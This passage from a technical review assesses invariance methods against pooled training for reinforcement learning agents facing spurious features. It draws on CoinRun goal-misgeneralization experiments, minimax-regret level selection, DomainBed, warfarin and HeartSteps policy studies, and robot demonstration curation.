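| Pooled training, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 75.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant policy optimization | 78.8 | 64.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

Invariant policy optimization did better with three environments than plain pooled training did with ten. But even with ten environments, invariant policy optimization had a cost 35% higher than the 32.1 achieved by an agent that observes the state directly.

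The two-layer policy is an important comparison because it has no invariance term. It can represent the same linear policies as the one-layer version, but Song and colleagues had found that the extra layer steers gradient descent towards policies that rely less on the unstable block. With five environments and an unstable block of 100 numbers instead of 1,000, the two-layer policy had a cost of 36.3, compared with 42.5 for invariant policy optimization, or 38.5 with a learned encoder. With 2,000 unstable numbers, invariant policy optimization had the lower cost, at 59.4 compared with 79.1. Its advantage over the two-layer policy therefore depends on the amount of irrelevant input.

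In their last experiment, Sonar and colleagues changed the physics instead of adding a nuisance. A simulated robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, and they tested it on much stiffer doors:

| Friction at test | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, doors opened | 96.6% | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Invariant policy optimization, doors opened | 99.0% | 93.8% | 81.0% |

With five seeds and standard deviations of up to 14 points, the differences on the stiffer doors could easily be due to chance. The way the robot opened the door is more informative. Invariant policy optimization learned to hook the handle on all five seeds. PPO did so on one seed, pushed with the outside of the hook on three, and mixed the two on the fifth. Hooking and pushing both work on loose doors, but hooking is more reliable on stiff ones.

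### Shuffled states instead of labelled environments

Ding and colleagues train on one environment and create the missing variation themselves. In one of their tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube that is always green on the left side of the table and red on the right. A hidden confounder ties the colour to the position, and at test they swap the colours. They don't try to estimate the confounder. They imitate the effect of changing it by altering recorded states:

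1. Pick a recorded state $s_t$ and one of its variables, $i$, at random.
2. Find another recorded state $s_k$ that differs a lot in variable $i$ but is otherwise similar, by maximising
$$\frac{(s_t^i - s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j \ne i} (s_t^j - s_k^j)^2}.$$
3. Copy the value of variable $i$ from $s_k$ into $s_t$.
4. Use a learned model to predict the reward and next state that would follow, and train the agent on a mixture of real and altered data.

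Training penalises the model for each link between variables. This makes the model less likely to use the cube's colour to predict how the cube moves, so it can make sensible predictions for combinations that were not in its training data.

They compared their method with ordinary SAC on four driving tasks and four manipulation tasks. A score of 1 is SAC's reward in the training environment:

| What the agent sees in training | SAC at test | With altered states at test |
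|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| The other car always drives aggressively | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Trucks are slow, motorcycles are fast | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| The cube's colour matches its position | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| The cube and the plate are on the same side | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| The shape of the dirt matches the cube's position | 0.16 | 0.85 |
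| Near doors have low handles, far doors have high ones | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The improvement is large, and the method lost little performance in the training environment, where it scored at least 0.92 on every task. In four of the tasks, including those with the plate and the door handle, both correlated variables matter. A robot needs both the door's position and the handle's height. An encoder that dropped either one would fail, so methods that only remove features can't solve this problem.

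Instead of using a second environment, Ding and colleagues assume that the state variables can recombine freely and that each depends on few others. Their tests suit the first assumption because most of the shifts recombine familiar values. They acknowledge that a swap can break a real causal link. The method performed well when they altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but above 80% its performance fell in both training and test environments. It has been demonstrated only on states of 12 to 110 numbers, where swapping one variable makes sense, unlike swapping one pixel in an image.

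They also tried DBC, which learns features by bisimulation without environment labels. It averaged 0.27 at test, below SAC's 0.40. But it averaged only 0.49 in the training environments, which means that much of its poor performance was unrelated to spurious features.

### A stronger shortcut

The older experiments might seem dated if standard agents had since become robust to planted features. A test by da Costa Cunha and colleagues suggests that they haven't. It adds eight numbers to cart-pole's four state variables. In the four training environments these numbers point to the best action, and at test they are pure noise. The table gives average returns, with a maximum of 500:

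| Version of cart-pole | PPO with all 12 inputs, training | PPO with all 12 inputs, test | PPO with the 4 state variables, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 347 |

For comparison, Bica and colleagues report that random actions earn about 19 in standard cart-pole, so the agent lost essentially all its skill despite training on four environments. With the heavier pole, the shortcut was useful while the correlation held. Agents that used it earned 490 in training, and those without it earned only 346.

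The agents with four inputs relied on someone picking the state variables by hand, but the same set-up would make a good test for MISA or invariant policy optimization. If these methods were given all 12 inputs, their scores on the standard version would show how much of the gap between 15 and 500 an invariance method can close without that manual selection.

### Choosing settings without the test environment

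Someone must choose the strength of every penalty, and a good choice is easy to recognise only in the test environment. Zhang and colleagues publish a list of settings for their cart-pole experiment, but it omits the weights on MISA's reward and classifier terms.

The choice of tuning data can matter more than the method. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* compares methods on Colored-MNIST, where digits have misleading colours, using settings from Arjovsky and colleagues. Accuracy in the test environment was 68.7% for REx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for pooled training, but the paper notes that some of its scores came from tuning on the test set. On a benchmark that allowed tuning only with data from the training environments, the same three methods scored 52.1%, 51.8% and 52.0% on the coloured digits. That benchmark averages over several test environments, so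 its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the invariance methods no longer had an advantage over pooled training.

The benchmark also includes three collections of ordinary pictures whose environments differ in natural ways, such as one containing photographs and another sketches. The three methods were within 1.4 percentage points of each other on every collection. These are classification tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents, but they suggest that a method's success with a planted feature is a poor guide to its success with natural ones.

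Good settings can also be rare. The REx paper tested 340 random combinations of settings on harder versions of the coloured-digit test. When the training environments differed most in their mix of digits or shades, IRM never did better than guessing, while REx did better than guessing in 2% to 24% of trials.

Held-out data from the training environments can favour the wrong settings. In a simulation from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* with two similar training environments, the correct predictor has an average squared error of 1 in every environment, but a predictor that uses spurious features can have a lower error in the training environments.

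For its walking and finger-spinning tasks, the REx paper chose the settings on cart-pole instead. This is sensible when a similar task is available in a simulator. Another option is to hold out one training environment and choose the settings that work best there. But most of the experiments above had only two training environments, so holding one out would leave only one, and an invariance term needs at least two to compare.

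## Experiments with varied training environments and no invariance term

In several of the controlled experiments, pooled training performed nearly as well as the invariance methods, or would have with more data. Varied training environments may therefore remove most spurious features by themselves, leaving little for an invariance term to add. The most direct evidence comes from simple video games in which researchers varied the training levels and trained the agent without an invariance term.

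### When pooled data are enough

There is a theoretical case for this explanation. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that in a contextual bandit with no hidden variables, ordinary training on pooled data already gives the best worst-case reward. To see why, let $m(x,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ after observation $x$. Their environments can change how often each observation occurs, but not how the reward depends on the action and the variables behind it. If nothing is hidden, $m(x,a)$ is the same in every environment, and so is the best action:

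$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a m(x,a).$$

A policy that takes this action after every observation is optimal in each environment, including the worst one. Pooling the data doesn't change $m$, so pooled training finds the same policy. The result also holds when some variables are hidden, as long as the observed ones account for every difference in reward between environments.

The strongest assumption is coverage, which requires every environment to be able to produce every observation. If this held, varied environments would be unnecessary, because the agent would eventually see every observation in a single one. Real environments don't provide full coverage, and adding more of them fills some of the gaps. A gap remained in the thermostat example because the thermostat always read the same value in training, so the agent had no data on other readings even though nothing was hidden from it.

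The argument also requires a policy flexible enough to take the best action after every observation. A simpler policy has to trade off performance on some observations against others, and the best trade-off depends on how often each observation occurs, which differs between environments. Finally, training has to find the exact optimum.

The same reasoning should apply to a block MDP, where each observation identifies the latent state. It doesn't apply to the noisy sensor and its rescaled copy, because the agent could not observe the true state there.

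### Thousands of levels for general skill

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) used a platform game, CoinRun, to show how much variety an agent needs in training to play well on new levels. They designed the game so that a computer can generate any number of levels. The character starts on the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a single coin, the only source of reward, on the far right.

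They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, of which each agent met about two million. Every agent had 256 million time steps of training, however many levels it saw. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
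|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network needed 4,000 levels to bring the gap between training and new levels below two percentage points, and the small one needed 16,000. The number of levels needed therefore depends on both the learner and the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap fell below one point only at 64,000 mazes.

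Cobbe and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation from 500 CoinRun training levels. Covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles helped, as did penalising large network weights. Making some of the agent's actions random helped more than either. None of these techniques uses environment labels or compares environments.

### A few moved coins

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always on the far right, so going right and going for the coin earned the same reward. When they tested the agent with the coin in random places, it avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on many levels did not remove the spurious relation between going right and reward, because that relation held in every level.

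An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so most of the trained agent's coins were probably just in its way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found further evidence of this when they made the coin invisible and their agent's average reward barely changed.

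Koch and colleagues separately counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. They trained further agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and their plot shows that the second kind of failure became less common as this share rose. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), by jbkjr and Langosco, describes the same experiment. A reader, adamShimi, commented that a share of 2% had cut this failure to about a third of its original rate, but that agents died or got stuck more often. These agents may have learned that going right was not enough before they were good at finding the coin.

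Shah and colleagues spread all the coins evenly over the last 20% of the level, instead of placing a few of them anywhere. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the first 80% during training. Presumably, running to the end missed enough coins that the agent had to learn what a coin looks like, which doesn't depend on where the coin is.

In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always around, so shields are nearly always useful. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in longer ones after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because the agents then also experienced the game without monsters.

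### When a small share is too small

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. They drew new training levels at random from a fixed mixture and used no invariance term:

| Task | Usual training level | Altered level | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
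| Find the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Find the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents navigated well but headed for the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish task. The CoinRun result, where a 2% share made a large difference, therefore does not hold in general.

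Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small share of training levels that break the spurious relation may not be enough. Suppose this share is $\alpha$ and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that relies on the relation loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce this agent. This result is consistent with the pooling theorem, which assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

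The loss can be small in CoinRun. If 2% of coins are in random places and an agent that runs right picks up more than half of those by accident, it misses the coin in fewer than 1% of all levels. Cobbe and colleagues' best agents failed on 1.7% of new levels, so a loss of this size would be hard to notice. Yet the agents of Koch and colleagues mostly learned to go for the coin, which is consistent with the theorem because it shows only that training can end with the wrong agent.

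### Why the two counts differ

The experiments measure different things, so they do not show that general skill takes thousands of environments while breaking one spurious relation takes only a few. Cobbe and colleagues drew the training and test levels from the same distribution and asked how many levels an agent must see before it stops relying on the details of individual ones. Each new level adds another layout of platforms and obstacles. Training on more levels of the same kind can completely close the gap between training and test performance without changing the agent's reliance on the coin's position.

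The share of moved coins measures how often the spurious relation fails, which determines how much reward the agent loses by relying on it. It doesn't show how many levels the agent needs in total. If Koch and colleagues used their usual 100,000 levels, even 2% is many levels, about 2,000.

The number of environments needed also depends on what counts as an environment. CoinRun needs thousands if each level is one, but it has only two if the levels with the coin on the right form one environment and those with a randomly placed coin form another. The second count is closer to the one in the proofs for ICP and IRM, which assume plenty of data from each environment and concern how many different relations the agent has to see. A user with data from two hospitals or kitchens should therefore compare that number with the number of environments in the theorems, not with CoinRun's 16,000 levels.

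### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If altered levels are rare, one remedy is to show them to the agent more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this without knowing in advance which levels are altered. They use the agent's regret in each level, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. An agent that runs to a corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those.

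In the ideal case, this solves the problem. If the agent can observe the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose largest regret is at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mixture of levels, however rare the altered ones were in training.

Practical versions only approximate this. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and another also makes random edits to them. In the task with the cheese in the corner, both worked when 1% of the levels were altered, while ordinary training needed 10%. The editing version worked in all three tasks at every tested share of altered levels above zero, but only when the best possible return was calculated exactly. In the task with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best possible return from the agent's best past attempt did worse than ordinary training. The estimates were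 poor because agents seldom achieve a high return by chance when chests are rare.

These methods failed too when there were no altered levels, unless the edits could create some. The approach also needs correct rewards in the altered levels and usually a simulator that can produce them. With those, it does much of what an invariance method does, without using environment labels.

Armstrong and colleagues address the case in which the coin is at the right-hand end of every rewarded level. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compares these levels with recordings from 50 altered levels that contain no reward information. It produces two possible explanations of the reward: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the first, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent that pursued both goals, without the human choice, got it in 65.4%.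 The information that distinguished the two goals came from the unrewarded recordings and the person.

### Pooled training on image benchmarks

The strongest challenge to invariance terms came from image classification. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, the benchmark on which REx and IRM had no advantage over pooled training. They found that carefully tuned pooled training performed as well as methods designed to generalize to new environments. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues cited this work and wrote that such methods "hardly beat the baseline on image data".

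The two kinds of test in DomainBed probably favour pooling for different reasons. When one environment contains photographs and another sketches, a picture's style is only weakly related to what it shows, so pooled training gains little from using style and an invariance term has little to remove. The coloured digits do contain a strong spurious feature, but tuning on data from the training environments rewards settings that use it.

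Later results have been less one-sided. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 coloured-digit experiments, IRM beat pooled training, although making the environments more diverse mattered more than the choice of method. DomainBed's result is a good reason to require a well-tuned pooled baseline, but it doesn't show that invariance terms never help.

### Invariances that come from the training objective

Ordinary training also teaches a network to ignore some differences between observations, and which differences it ignores depends on the algorithm. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks on images of a maze with six successive left-or-right choices. The networks were identical except for their final layers. One learned to solve the maze with DQN, which estimates the return of each action, and the other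 with PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly.

They then measured how similarly each network represented pairs of positions. Some pairs were equivalent in the structure of the task, such as two junctions that are mirror images, while others shared only the same best action. The equivalence used here is an MDP homomorphism, which allows the actions to be swapped between positions. Bisimulation is narrower and would not group the mirrored junctions, because the same action has different results at each.

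DQN learned similar representations for structurally equivalent positions, while PPO did so for positions with the same best action. Overlap between these two groups could have confused the comparison, but it was small. Of all pairs, 2.4% were structurally equivalent and 30% shared a best action, and 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also structurally equivalent.

DQN learns from stored experience and PPO from fresh experience, so Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which estimates returns from fresh experience. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective matters more than how the agent collects its data. They found a similar pattern in cart-pole and the video game Pong. On selected Atari games, the algorithms that captured the task's structure transferred better.

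PPO's grouping resembles the coarsest abstraction that Walsh and colleagues considered, which preserves only the best action. Such a grouping can drop features, such as wallpaper, that never affect the best action, but it is likely to keep a feature that predicts the best action in training. The experiment doesn't test this directly because it used a single maze environment with no planted nuisance variables.

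Two parts of the same agent can also learn different spurious features. Koch and colleagues found that the critic of their CoinRun agent assigned high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to keep moving right. An invariance penalty on the critic alone might therefore correct its estimates without stopping the actor from moving right.

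There is much less evidence about language models. Halvagal and colleagues report that both kinds of grouping appear in a language model's internal representations, depending on how the prompt describes a navigation task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown values that it had to ask for. None of the examples showed a problem being answered without a question. When a new problem had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. Neither experiment trained a language-model agent in environments with different nuisance features.

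### What an invariance term could still add

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that pooling works only when the true feature predicts the target better than the spurious one on the pooled data. In the first version of the two-bit example by Kamath and colleagues, the unstable input was right more often than the stable one, so pooled training relied on it and failed when its relation to the target reversed. More data from the same two environments would not have helped, because the unstable input added information about the target. The pooling theorem doesn't apply here, since the observed variables don't account for the differences between environments.

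An agent may also rely on the spurious feature because it is easier to learn. In CoinRun the coin is in plain view and fully determines the reward, but moving right is a simpler rule. Koch and colleagues saw a similar preference when they trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, although shape and colour had been equally reliable in training. In cases like these, the pooling theorem suggests that better coverage and longer training should eventually be enough.

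Koch and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors could help with this second problem too, but their experiments don't include one. A fair test would separate the effect of the invariance term from the effect of having environment labels. The IRM objective adds up the average error in each environment, so an environment with 1% of the data counts as much as one with 99%. Pooled training could use the same labels to weight both environments equally. In the maze games, this would raise the weight on altered levels from 1% to 50%, far above the 10% share at which ordinary training worked.

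## Studies on medical data and physical robots

In the games, researchers chose what would differ between levels and knew which feature the agent should ignore. In a real application, an environment may be a hospital, a continent, a user or a room, and its label may only roughly indicate what differs. Because nobody knows the full causal graph, researchers can't compare a method with an agent that sees only the right variables unless they add a spurious feature themselves.

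Policies are also harder to evaluate. A hospital can't use an untested policy on patients just to see how well it works, so researchers have to judge it from existing records. These usually show what happened under the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened under another.

Studies of this kind can show whether hospitals or users differ enough for an invariance test to be useful. They can't show that the variables a method keeps are causes, because there is no known graph to check them against. Three medical studies handle these limits differently:

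| Data | Environments | Source of the differences | How researchers judged a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | Four clusters of research groups | Natural, then a planted variable | Distance from each patient's best dose |
| Walking suggestions | 27 users | Natural | Simulated step counts |
| Intensive care | Three sets of patients | Planted variables | Agreement with clinicians |

### Warfarin doses on four continents

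Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose depends on a patient's genes, health and background. Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) tested d-invariant policies on the records of about 5,700 warfarin patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The dataset doesn't list the continent, so they sorted the groups into four clusters by the racial make-up of their patients and used the clusters as environments.

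The agent chooses a low, medium or high dose. Unusually, the data include the best dose $Y$ for each patient, so the researchers could calculate the reward for every choice:

$$R(a) = -\,|Y - m(a)|,$$

where $m(a)$ is the median best dose in the chosen range. (The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the agent would earn most for the worst dose.) The treatment decisions were artificial. A simulated doctor chose doses using only body mass index, and the learner saw only the reward for the chosen dose.

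Saengkyongam and colleagues kept the ten most predictive features, two of them genetic, which gives 1,024 possible subsets. Their method selected the 20 subsets with the highest p-values in the invariance test, then kept the three of those with the highest estimated reward. One baseline selected the three best subsets by estimated reward alone, and another used all ten features. They trained each method on three clusters and tested it on the fourth.

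All three methods performed about equally well on every held-out cluster, so requiring invariance neither helped nor hurt. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the test clusters may not have differed much from the training ones.

They also searched for causes of the reward by intersecting the accepted subsets, as ICP does, but the intersection was empty. However, every accepted subset contained either the patient's race or VKORC1, the gene for the enzyme that warfarin blocks. They concluded that at least one of the two is a causal ancestor of the reward. The empty set therefore failed the test, which means the clusters did differ, but the differences didn't harm a policy trained on pooled data.

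The finding about race needs particular caution because race also defined the clusters. Suppose unmeasured ancestry affects the dose, and recorded race is a good proxy for ancestry. Accounting for race would then remove most of the difference between clusters, and a subset containing race could pass the invariance test even if race itself had no effect on the dose.

In a second, partly artificial version, Saengkyongam and colleagues hid the two genetic features and added a variable that carried information about them:

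$$X_{\text{new}} = \gamma_e\,(\beta \cdot X_{\text{genes}}).$$

The weights $\beta$ came from a regression of the best dose on the genetic features. The multiplier $\gamma_e$ differed between clusters, much as the scaling of the copies did in cart-pole. The simulated doctor now used this variable as well as body mass index.

This time the invariance method outperformed both baselines on most test clusters. It nearly matched a version designed to ignore the planted variable. It failed on the third cluster, where it kept the variable, possibly because the relation differed too little among the other three clusters for the test to detect the difference. Three training environments were therefore not always enough to remove even a variable designed to be unstable.

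They also grouped the subsets by how well they predicted reward in training. Within each group, subsets with higher p-values tended to earn more in the test cluster. This suggests that the p-value provides useful information beyond predictive power, at least when an unstable variable has been deliberately added.

### Walking suggestions for individual users

The 2023 paper on effect-invariance uses data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of a phone app that encouraged people to walk. Up to five times a day, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion. Saengkyongam and colleagues left out users who never interacted with the app and treated each of the remaining 27 as an environment, with about 160 decisions per user. The app recorded which user each decision belonged to, so the environment labels are known directly and no proxy is needed. Because the suggestions were randomized, their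 effect can be estimated without guessing why each one was sent.

The outcome was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. For user $u$ in context $X$, they modelled its average as

$$\alpha_u \cdot g(X) + T\,\beta_u \cdot f(X),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 otherwise. The first term describes how much the person walks anyway, and the second describes the effect of the suggestion. The features $f(X)$ were the time of day, the user's location, how often they used the app, and how much their step count at that time of day had varied over the past week.

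No subset of these four features passed the test of full invariance, which is unsurprising because some people walk more than others. Effect-invariance allows such differences because it concerns only the effect of a suggestion. Five subsets passed the weaker test of effect-invariance at the 5% level. Time of day alone, step variation alone and the two together had p-values between 0.53 and 0.61. The other two subsets included location and had p-values of 0.08 and 0.09, so slightly more data might have ruled them out. Every subset that included app use had a p-value close to zero.

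To test the resulting policies, the researchers left out one user at a time and trained on the other 26. The trial was over, so they couldn't try a policy on the user left out. Instead, they fitted the model above to that user's records and simulated 1,000 decisions from it. The policy based on effect-invariant features did slightly better on average than a policy that used all four features, and better for 17 of the 27 users. A test that accounts for the sizes of the differences gave a p-value of 0.008.

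That p-value probably overstates the evidence. If chance alone decided which policy did better for each user, a given policy would win for at least 17 of 27 users about 12% of the time, so the result depends on the wins being larger than the losses. The 27 comparisons also aren't independent, because any two training sets share 25 users. The simulation assumes the same kind of linear effect as the invariance test, so it can't reveal errors in that assumption. It also treats each decision separately, although a person who gets five suggestions a day may start to ignore them.

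Of the three medical datasets, only HeartSteps and the original warfarin records have environments that differ naturally. Invariance methods gave no benefit on one and a small benefit in simulated outcomes on the other, so this evidence for them is thin. The 2026 light-tunnel experiment by Kühne and colleagues used a physical device, but the experimenters chose the interventions, and the task was prediction rather than control.

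### Ventilators in intensive care

Bica and colleagues tested invariant causal imitation learning on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. The imitator had to copy clinicians' decisions about putting patients on a mechanical ventilator. Each observation contained 52 measurements, such as heart rate and haemoglobin, for each of the last four hours, or 208 numbers in total.

The researchers formed three sets of 2,000 patients, two for training and one for testing. To make the sets differ, they added 20 artificial variables. Each matched the clinician's decision with probability 0.1 in one training set, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test set. They compared these variables to an irrelevant second illness that is common among treated patients in some hospitals.

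The method agreed with the clinicians on an average of 85.5% of test decisions over 10 runs. Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action, scored 78.3%, and the best of three other imitation methods scored 79.4%. Adding an IRM penalty raised behaviour cloning to 79.1% but lowered the scores of the other three.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the planted variables. If they were drawn independently, an imitator that did the opposite of what most of them indicated would agree with clinicians on more than 99% of training decisions and fewer than 1% of test decisions. Behaviour cloning scored far above 1%, so either it hardly used these variables or the researchers generated them differently. An imitator trained without them would have been a useful baseline.

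All three sets come from one database, so the experiment also avoids the problems that differences between hospitals' patients would cause for the method's classifier term. Agreement with clinicians doesn't show whether patients would do better. Bica and colleagues acknowledge that a method that copies experts also copies their mistakes.

### Choosing a robot's demonstrations

Researchers can test a new policy on a physical robot, but each trial takes time, so they usually run few. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one such experiment, first reported in *CUPID* (2025). A robot arm had to take a particular book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically, because a horizontal pull would make the upper book fall. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of horizontal and vertical pulls, but each motion occurred more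 often with one background colour.

The test always used a white background, which was associated with horizontal pulling in training. A policy trained on the demonstrations succeeded in 44% of trials and often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top.

The remedy was to remove the demonstrations that did the most harm. CUPID runs the policy and estimates how each demonstration $\xi$ affected its success:

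$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb E_\tau\!\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trial with $H$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the trial succeeds and $-1$ if it fails. The term $I$ estimates how much training on action $a$ in state $s$ makes the policy more likely to take action $a'$ in state $s'$. If a trial fails because the robot knocks down a book, the score drops for demonstrations that made the robot's actions in that trial more likely.

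After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, the success rate rose from 11 of 25 trials to 21 of 25 (84%), an increase that is unlikely to be chance. Many of the removed demonstrations were horizontal pulls against a white background. The test doesn't show how the new policy would behave against other colours.

Two methods that select demonstrations by quality barely helped, because they tended to select the smoother horizontal pulls. A third method, which trains a classifier to tell successful trials from failed ones, apparently linked failure to the book on top instead of the background.

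This experiment used no invariance penalty or environment labels, but CUPID used the results of 25 trials, evidently run under the test conditions. Invariance methods usually don't have such results. In another of Agia's tasks, a robot could slide a bin under a shelf or pick it up and place it there. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy failed every time, while policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID chose succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Comparing the training demonstrations with each other could not have revealed that sliding would stop working.

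The bookshelf recordings would also make a good test for invariance methods if someone labelled them by background colour. The correct motion depends on whether there is a book on top, whatever the colour, so IRM could keep that feature. A classifier term might remove it, because books on top are more common with one background than the other.

### Masking irrelevant parts of the state

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, use neither environment labels nor trials under test conditions. They assume that the robot's state consists of relevant entries $\mu$ and nuisance entries $\eta$, and that the expert's policy $\pi^*$ ignores the nuisance entries:

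$$\pi^*(\mu, \eta) = \pi^*(\mu, \eta') \quad \text{for all } \eta, \eta'.$$

Changing $\eta$ therefore doesn't change the expert's action. The robot isn't told which entries belong to $\eta$, so it learns a mask that multiplies the state features before they reach its policy. Ordinary imitation training adjusts the mask and the policy together, with no added penalty. The mask should preserve the influence of features that consistently help predict the expert's action and suppress the others.

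This works only if the nuisance features vary separately from the relevant ones. In a simple linear version, the robot's action is

$$a = w\,(m_1 \mu + m_2 \eta),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask's weights. If $\eta$ equals $\mu$ in every demonstration, the two weights get identical updates, and training can't tell which feature matters. A flower that always hangs directly above the sink would cause this problem. The method also needs a state whose entries already separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones. Parekh and colleagues suggest using a pretrained vision-language model to identify each object in the image.

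The TransMASK paper compares its method with other ways of learning features for imitation, in simulation and on real robots. The abstract reports an improvement of at least 30% in environments unlike those in training. The introduction reports about 9% higher success when the surroundings change, presumably from a different set of tests.

Given demonstrations on several tables, TransMASK could learn to ignore the table without labels showing which one each demonstration used. Labels would matter more if the table's colour helped predict the expert's action in a way that differed between rooms. TransMASK could then keep the colour as a useful feature, while a method that compared the rooms could detect the difference.
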